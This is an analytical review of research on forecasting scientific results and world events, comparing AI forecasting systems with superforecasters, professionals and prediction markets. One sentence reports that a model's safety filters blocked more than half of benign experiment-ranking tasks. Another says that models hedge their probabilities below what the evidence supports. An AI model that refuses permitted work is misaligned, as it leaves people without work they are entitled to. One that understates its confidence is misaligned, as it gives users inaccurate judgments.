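In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began a much larger programme called SCORE. According to The New York Times (2026), DARPA hoped that AI could predict which studies to trust, but researchers first had to collect far more data on replication. Two teams gathered human forecasts for 3,000 social-science papers. The Replication Markets team used surveys and markets, while the repliCATS team had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically.

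Most of these forecasts could never be scored against a result. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes plans to test about 250 of the 3,000 claims, or one in twelve. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents, pays $1 if the claim replicates, and is refunded if nobody tests it. A trader who believes the claim has a 60% chance of replicating expects to make 20 cents if someone tests it, but less than 2 cents overall, which is too little to justify an hour of reading.

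The team therefore also used "surrogate scoring", which grades each forecast against an estimate of the outcome built from other people's forecasts and corrected for their likely errors. This method can reward forecasts on questions that never resolve, but it depends on the quality of the other forecasts and will reward a mistake that everyone shares. In the COVID-19 project, the average forecast of the five forecasters with the best surrogate scores was right 76% of the time, but the p-value rule did equally well.

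*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two papers. For a randomly chosen pair of findings, one that replicated and one that did not, each team had about a 76% chance of having given the higher forecast to the one that replicated. The higher success rates in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 76% and 78%, are for the best-performing metric.

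SCORE's three automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. This may be partly because they were built to predict human experts' assessments.

A public contest has since produced better results, though not steadily. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat a constant forecast of 50%. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, but only 8 of 15 did in the third, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The third round used only 41 claims, drawn from health research instead of SCORE. These claims replicated less often than those in the earlier rounds, so models that had learned the old success rate would have been too optimistic. These figures somewhat overstate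 the teams' performance because they count only each team's best model.

### Predicting new experiments

Predicting the result of a new experiment is harder than predicting a replication, because there is no earlier result to go on. The best evidence on how accurately people do this comes from a website where researchers post studies before releasing the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people were consistently accurate across studies, and DellaVigna and Vivalt call them "superforecasters",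 using the term more loosely than the Good Judgment Project does.

Early tests seemed to show language models beating specialists. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 summaries of neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with a different result. Models chose the real version 81% of the time, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between versions, so they were using some of the study's background and method. But a forecaster doesn't normally see the true result as one of two options, and a model may also notice which version someone has edited.

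In another early study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the real effect.

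All these tests of models are backtests, meaning that the testers already knew the results. The danger is that the results were also in the model's training data, so it could recall them instead of predicting them. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorised text and found none, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A stronger safeguard is to use only results that became public after the model's training data ended.

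In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested AI models on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The models were given the researchers' plans but no internet access. Vivalt also searched talks, abstracts and news reports for earlier disclosures of the results, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. Its typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15.

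That error sounds tiny partly because most of the real effects were small. A fairer comparison is with simple rules, using the average squared error:

| Forecast for the 21 papers | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was 39% below that of the better rule. The models still beat that rule when Vivalt removed the papers they had forecast best, up to about half the sample, so a few leaked results can't explain the advantage. But the sample may have been unusually easy, because Vivalt could match only a minority of the original 14,103 questions to usable results, and well-documented studies may be the most predictable. The study also had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show that AI forecasts results better than people do.

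Laboratory results seem harder to forecast. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models up to eight hours to rank experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine by their results. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, though its safety filters blocked more than half of the tasks. Across all the models, a typical ranking had about 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Tu and colleagues made the tasks difficult on purpose, avoiding results that simply followed a trend and choosing tasks partly by how GPT-6 Astra had done in trials.

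For another 16 tasks, Tu and colleagues used unpublished experiments, which rules out leaks. Nearly all the models still beat chance, but their scores depended heavily on what the experiment measured. When predicting how well ten battery electrolytes conduct electricity, every model scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When predicting the range of voltages that similar electrolytes can withstand, no model scored above 0.07, and some scored well below zero. An average score would therefore be of little use to a chemist deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

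Evidence conflicts on whether a forecaster's confidence can help with that decision. In Vivalt's study, the 80% ranges given by five of the six models contained between 75% and 83% of results, and wider ranges went with larger errors. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested models on 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, found that they were correct about 20% of the time however confident they were. The models may be better at judging their own knowledge in economics, where most effects are small, than in laboratory science.

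Combining several models may not help much either, because averaging cancels errors that differ between forecasters but not errors they share. Tu and colleagues found that the models' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33).

### Forecasts of AI and epidemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a problem-solving test. The general forecasters gave similar answers.

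Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so their forecasts were wrong by at least five years. The risk estimates are much harder to check, because a year without such an epidemic is likely whether an estimate is accurate or five times too high.

A later survey raises doubts about the 1.5%. After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about nearly the same event in 2028, and the median forecast was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents and the exact definition of the event were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people may overstate how much a future discovery would change their minds.

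Parry and colleagues mainly wanted forecasts of the results of a randomised trial on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the main tasks, but 5% did, slightly fewer than in the group without AI. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%, though both groups of forecasters were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on a test but overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so their errors about AI don't all run in one direction.

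### Which discoveries will be made

A scientist chooses an experiment's question, method and measurement before anyone forecasts its result. Forecasting discoveries instead means judging which of many possible lines of research will succeed, and when.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test from 4,760 scientific advances. When given four options, GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance 79% of the time, the best result of the six models. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49% of the time, worse than the 57% it would have got by always answering no. Its predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late.

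These results probably understate the models' forecasting ability. GPT-5.4 also did no better than chance on advances from before its training cutoff, so the difficulty of predicting the future isn't the only reason for its poor results. The yes-or-no questions describe very specific findings, most of which a sensible forecaster would consider unlikely, but a large share had to come true because Wu and colleagues took them from published work. The date questions cover only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so a forecaster who allowed for delays would look too slow because the sample excludes advances with long delays. The models are also older than those in the November studies.

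Other tests have the same problem of starting from discoveries someone eventually made. *PreScience* (2026) includes tasks on predicting a future paper's contribution, its collaborators and the earlier work it builds on, but each task starts from a paper that exists. A real forecast would also have to account for all the projects that failed.

Even with a complete list of possible discoveries, forecasts can score well without helping a funding agency choose which ones to support. Suppose a field has 1,000 possible discoveries, each with a 1% chance of happening this year. A forecaster who says 1% for every one will be well calibrated and get an average Brier score of about 0.01, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. About ten of the discoveries will happen, but their forecasts will be the same as those for all the others.

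## AI systems tested against top human forecasters and market prices

Most tests of AI models on scientific results had no strong human opponents, but AI forecasters have competed with top human forecasters and market prices on politics, economics and current affairs. The best systems now do about as well as the best people on short-term questions. It is less clear how much information they add beyond the market prices that many of them read.

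### One question, step by step

In early 2026 Metaculus, the public forecasting site, asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the document that registers shares for sale to the US public, before 15 March. An AI forecaster might work through the question like this (the numbers are invented):

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks and whether a confidential draft would count.
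2. It searches for news, choosing each search in light of the last. If an article mentions a confidential draft, the next search might be about how long companies usually wait before filing publicly.
3. It looks for a base rate. If 10 out of 100 similar companies filed within two months of such reports, it starts at 10% and adjusts for what is different about OpenAI.
4. It repeats the whole process several times. Five runs give 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 37%, because the last run mistook a confidential draft for a public filing.
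5. It combines the runs. A simple average would be 12%, but a "supervisor" model notices the disagreement, searches again, finds no public filing and settles on 6%.
6. It recalibrates the answer with a formula fitted to past questions, which lowers 6% to 1.6%.

Systems combine these steps differently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the company Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and searches, discards old or irrelevant pages, and uses one model to weigh the reasoning of several others. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that has a supervisor and a final recalibration.

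The usual recalibration method is Platt scaling. If p is the system's probability and p′ the corrected one, then

ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b

When b is zero, this is the extremizing formula that the Good Judgment Project used, and a = 1.5 turns 6% into 1.6%. The Project extremized because its forecasters had each seen only part of the evidence. Alur and colleagues use the formula because they found that language models hedge, answering 60%, for example, when the evidence supports 85%. They suspect that training on human feedback makes the models too cautious.

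Metaculus runs its own, simpler bots, which search the news once, answer a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and combine the answers. The prompt, printed in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario leading to each possible outcome. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which is close to what the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers.

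### Which steps improve accuracy

The choice of model matters a lot. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt, each in a standard version and a version that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. This would happen by luck about once in 256 tries if the pairs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

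AI systems also forecast better when they can search for information, though the choice of search service doesn't seem to matter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that in a live test, the Bridgewater system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search (higher scores are worse). Metaculus compared eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups and found no clear winner.

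Averaging several runs of a system improves its forecasts because single runs are erratic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows five runs of the same system on the same question. All started at 50%, but they found different evidence and their forecasts diverged, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Compared with choosing one run at random, averaging them lowers the expected squared error by the square of that standard deviation, or about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is a large gain for a system whose squared error would otherwise average 0.15.

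It is less clear whether a supervisor improves on a plain average. Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to read all the runs and choose a final number did worse than the average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. When they told it to look for disagreements and search for facts that would settle them, it did better than the average. Murphy tried a version of this method on other questions and found it worse than averaging, but he gives no figures. Averaging is the safer choice until someone tests both methods on the same live questions.

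Murphy's own addition was a summary that the model updates after each search, with a probability, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, this added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points lower with it.

The evidence on recalibration is also mixed. Recalibration improved Metaculus bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in two early seasons, but Murphy found no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that his system could see a market price, which already moves an underconfident forecast in the right direction. With an older model, he found that recalibration helped more on questions without a market price.

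Developers call everything built around a model its "harness". *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good harness is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate is based on Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest, where the five best bots beat simple bots using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models gained about 0.9 points a month. It is probably too high, because the five best of 134 bots are likely to have been lucky as well as good. Alexander puts the lag at about six months.

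Harnesses have become more useful, though. One of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 the best of them came only 18th out of 173. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that season, so the improvement did not require a large company. The 15 most successful entrants in an autumn 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question, whereas Alexander says a team of superforecasters would need thousands of dollars and several weeks.

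### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

The best-known evidence for parity comes from ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes-or-no forecasting questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from regularly updated data. One was whether there would be more riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period than the recent average. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each half counts equally towards the overall score.

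ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty because forecasters join at different times and answer different questions. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market price implied a 30% chance of an event, a forecaster said 40%, and the event happened. The market's Brier score is 0.49 and the forecaster's is 0.36, so the adjusted score is −0.13. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. This lets ForecastBench compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions, through others who share questions with both.

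Systems on the main leaderboard, called the Tournament, can use any tools and see a market price for each market question. A Baseline leaderboard tests plain models without tools or prices.

In October 2025 the superforecasters' median forecast led the Tournament with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend linearly and expected models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, about four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity. However, the 2025 trend came from models with basic prompts and no access to news, while the systems that caught up used elaborate harnesses.

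The July announcement rests on tests of whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. None of these results shows that a system is as accurate as the superforecasters, since one might also expect a p-value of 0.14 if the superforecasters had a small but real lead and there were too few questions to confirm it.

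On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, and Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The Institute called the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance" and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to be public as of early December, and Alexander's survey of the field on 19 November still used the July comparison.

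### A human benchmark from 2024

All the superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the benchmark compares AI systems with forecasts from a single period, made by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound, because both teamwork and updating were associated with better scores in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

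The difficulty adjustment partly addresses the complaint about dates. In the Institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. But a simulation can't show that the links between 2024 and 2026 are sound, and the Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The human forecasters worked alone, and the benchmark is the median of 39 people's forecasts. Using the median removes much of each person's random error, but it doesn't include what they would have learned from one another.

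Superforecasters in a new human round would probably use AI assistants unless the organisers forbade it, so the round would not test unaided human skill either. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Institute values market questions because they often require judgment about one-off events, but its examples included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system that can quickly look up goal-scoring rates and temperature records has an advantage on both. Cassi's lead on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of judgment, though it is still evidence of accuracy.

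Some superforecasters raised another concern when the expert panel LEAP asked them when AI would beat the benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one who expected some system to beat it by chance eventually, because so many systems try every two weeks. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

### Answers that leak into backtests

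ForecastBench uses only questions about future events, so systems can't score well by finding the answers online. Many other claims of parity come from backtests, where answers can leak through searches and training data. A search engine may show an article's original publication date even though an editor later added the result. Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore answers they had learned differed by 52% from those of models that had never learned them.

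The Bridgewater system is the most careful example. On two past ForecastBench rounds it scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. If these leaks were spread at random, a system that reads 30 results per question would see at least one on 39% of questions. Most wouldn't give away the answer, but if leaks revealed it on just 3% of questions, they could account for the system's whole lead over the superforecasters.

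Alur and colleagues claim only that their system and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable, and a small leak would not overturn that. They also ran a live test in August 2025, where leaks were impossible. The system scored 0.100 and was competitive with the market, but the test's 64 market questions were too few to show which was more accurate. No superforecasters took part.

An earlier claim that an AI system had beaten the human crowd held up less well. A system described by Phan scored 0.093 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the crowd's 0.095 (lower is better). It had scored 0.100 before recalibration, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, could not reproduce the result on different questions.

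### Reading the market price

A benchmark's rules can allow AI systems to use market prices in their forecasts. ForecastBench gives Tournament models a market price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. A model that copies prices will usually score well because they are fairly accurate, but anyone with access to the prices could do the same.

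*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an informal forum analysis, examined how many forecasters had beaten the market price. It used 423,396 resolved forecasts from 572 entries and tested 527 of those entries, excluding a few reference models and entries with fewer than 50 resolved market questions. Of the 527, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple testing.

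The calculations are consistent with one another, but Dominus is misleading in saying that forecasters did worse than the price they were shown. Under the method described, the test compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, about ten days later. That later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. A model without search could therefore exactly copy the price it was shown and still score worse than the market. On a fairer comparison with the price shown, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries, or about three quarters, did no better than copying it would have. Many entries are old or simple models, so the count is weak evidence about the best systems.

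The finding that no entry was clearly better should also be read with caution, because the correction for 527 tests is strict. A single outstanding forecaster would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass it. Cassi's best system had a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters had 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for ranking so high on much the same data.

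The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved. They had seen a price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Both the superforecasters and the best system probably improved on the market price, but the evidence for each is limited.

Dominus also found that superforecasters' published index for market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. The index is

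index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where d is a forecaster's adjusted score and C is the average Brier score of market prices across all the questions. The superforecasters' d stayed at −0.017, but C rose as harder questions resolved, so their index fell. Index scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

Murphy ran a similar check against a baseline that uses no AI, only the market price on market questions and a base rate on dataset questions. In a backtest on 400 questions from autumn 2025, Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the index and the baseline scored 69.9, a significant difference. Cassi's and xAI's systems at the time scored slightly above the baseline and a third company's scored slightly below, but no difference was significant for these three. Murphy's system gained mostly on dataset questions, where it beat the baseline by 4.5 points. Its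 2.3-point lead on market questions could be due to chance. So far, AI forecasters have shown a clearer advantage over simple statistics than over markets.

An AI system can be less accurate than a prediction market and still help someone who already knows the market price. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the Bridgewater system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The Good Judgment Project's researchers had found the same when they combined traders' stated beliefs with prices. Some of the gain may come from random errors cancelling out, but a system that only copied the market price would have added nothing.

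### Federal Reserve decisions

The Financial Times compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters, in a backtest starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary of the article, the AI did only as well as the market. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

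Good Judgment also says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%. But if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters beat it by only 0.0064 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. One surprise would have cancelled the gains from 24 such successes. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so a test of this length covers too few decisions to show whether the superforecasters' certainty was skill or luck.

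The result suggests a limit on AI forecasters that depend on market prices. They may match a market where one exists, but that doesn't show how well they would forecast questions that nobody trades on, where they would be most useful.

### Live contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus has run the most direct comparison, because people and bots forecast the same future questions at about the same time. One team has ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus chooses for their records on its site and who are not necessarily superforecasters in the original sense. The other team has the ten bots with the best results on a separate set of questions, so luck on the contest questions can't have put a bot on the team. The spring 2026 contest had 99 scored questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

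The score for each question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column shows what each average would mean on a typical yes-or-no question.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% range | Bots' probability for the outcome if professionals gave it 70% |
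|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 69.8% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), and its range in the table is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The professionals have won all six contests on average score, but the last two margins could easily be chance. The first four contests showed no sign that bots were catching up, but the gap then almost closed within a year. The ranges for mid-2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, so this improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The further change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from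 chance (p = 0.784).

In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then. Wilson (2026) reported the narrower spring margin on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

In spring, the professionals were more accurate on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were few questions of each type.

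This scoring rule punishes confident mistakes severely. Suppose the professionals give an event a 90% chance and the bots 99.9%. If it happens, the bots gain about 10 points. If it doesn't, they lose about 461, enough to lower their average over 99 questions by almost 5 points. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes bots that mistook open questions for resolved ones and answered with near certainty, and one that lost 80 points on a question by confusing the units. A contest can therefore reward error-checking as much as judgment, and about 38% of the prizewinners in autumn 2025 limited how extreme their bots' forecasts could be.

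### Teams and individuals

Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. In summer, only the top four professionals did, although professionals held six of the top ten places. These rankings are less reliable than the team results because luck is more likely to move a competitor up or down when there are more of them.

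The professionals in these rankings could also see and discuss one another's forecasts during the three days they had for each question, so each person's score includes some of the benefit of working in a team. The bots worked separately. A fairer comparison of individuals would hide the professionals' forecasts from one another, and might show a smaller gap.

Combining bots helps up to a point. In spring the best bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding a bot helps if it is reasonably accurate and makes different mistakes from the others. The developer of the best open-source bot in spring included xAI's Grok model because its mistakes differed from those of the other models.

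### The Metaculus Cups

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to anyone. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August, while the summer Cup was still under way. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

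De Neufville reasonably compares the Cups to exhibition matches. In Aldous's simulations, the best forecaster rarely won a contest of 100 questions, and a Cup has about half as many. Entrants also differ widely in how many questions they answer. In spring, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd, ahead of about 97% of the 1,130 human entrants, but most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters, the bot was still 33rd. The smaller group is the better test of whether AI can match a committed expert.

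Diligence is still an advantage. De Neufville says Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He now thinks human forecasters often rely on judgment because they lack the time for a full analysis. If so, AI could match them without having equally good judgment.

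### Parity and superiority

Alexander writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. There is fairly good evidence that they equal it, but the evidence that they beat it comes mainly from ForecastBench's dataset questions and individual placings in the Cups. No AI team has yet beaten the Metaculus professionals over a season, and the superforecasters still ranked first overall on ForecastBench when the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity.

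A high p-value is not enough to show parity, because a contest with very few questions would almost guarantee one. Organisers could decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole 95% range lies within it. If they chose 5 points on Metaculus's scale, which is the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and about 67%, the spring result would just pass. The summer result would not, even though its average was closer to zero, because the scores varied more from question to question. A few hundred shared questions would give a much firmer answer than another season of about a hundred.

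Nearly all these contests use public questions that resolve within months and that a system can research online, so more such questions would not show how well AI systems forecast other kinds. *AI forecasting in 2026* found no published test on an organisation's internal questions, such as whether a project will finish on time or a new employee will work out. Staff who answer those questions know their colleagues and have read the relevant documents. An AI forecaster would need access to the same information and would have no market price to use.

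## Long-range, conditional and unresolvable questions

The contests between AI systems and people mostly used questions that resolve within months. Many of the questions people most want answered resolve decades from now, depend on a choice nobody has made yet, or never resolve. There is much less evidence on forecasting these questions, and most of it comes from small studies.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

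Many old predictions exist, but few can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, found many older long-range forecasts too vague to judge. One prediction from 1983 was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000, but it did not define "large" or "significant". Famous successes can't make up for this shortage, because people remember them for coming true. One example is John Maynard Keynes's 1919 warning that the Treaty of Versailles would lead to disaster.

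Tetlock collected a rare set of long-range forecasts whose deadlines have now passed. As a sideline to the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The 1997 group also estimated how likely each of 40 countries or borders was to change through secession, war or negotiation. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts after the last deadline passed in 2022.

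The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. "No change" means answering 0% every time. The last column shows the score from answering every case with the actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and deadline | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters | "No change" | Base rate, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
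| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' advantage therefore did not come only from predicting new nuclear powers more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

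Accuracy also fell less over longer periods on questions about nuclear weapons than on questions about borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score fell from 98% at 5 years to 97% at 25, and the others' fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 86% to 75%.

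These results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan tested its weapons right after India did, so there were arguably only two separate episodes. The statistical tests make the specialists' lead look more certain than it is because they treat 126 combinations of country and deadline as separate evidence. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with 10-point steps, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write 0%. Of all the answers, 65% were zero.

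The questions were also easy. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Few people in 1997 would have expected Sweden to build a nuclear weapon, for example. But easy questions improve everyone's scores, so they don't explain why the specialists did better than the other forecasters. The specialists kept their lead even when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases.

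### Why specialists did better on nuclear weapons

Three scholars of world politics published replies. According to Tetlock and colleagues' summary, one of them, Daniel Treisman, thinks expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders have not noticed. Building a bomb requires particular materials, skills and motives, which a specialist can check one by one. Borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to do the same. This is plausible, but using it to choose forecasters would require judging how regular a subject is before seeing the results.

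Poast gives a similar explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. A newspaper reader can follow a border dispute fairly well but is likely to underestimate how hard it is to make a nuclear weapon.

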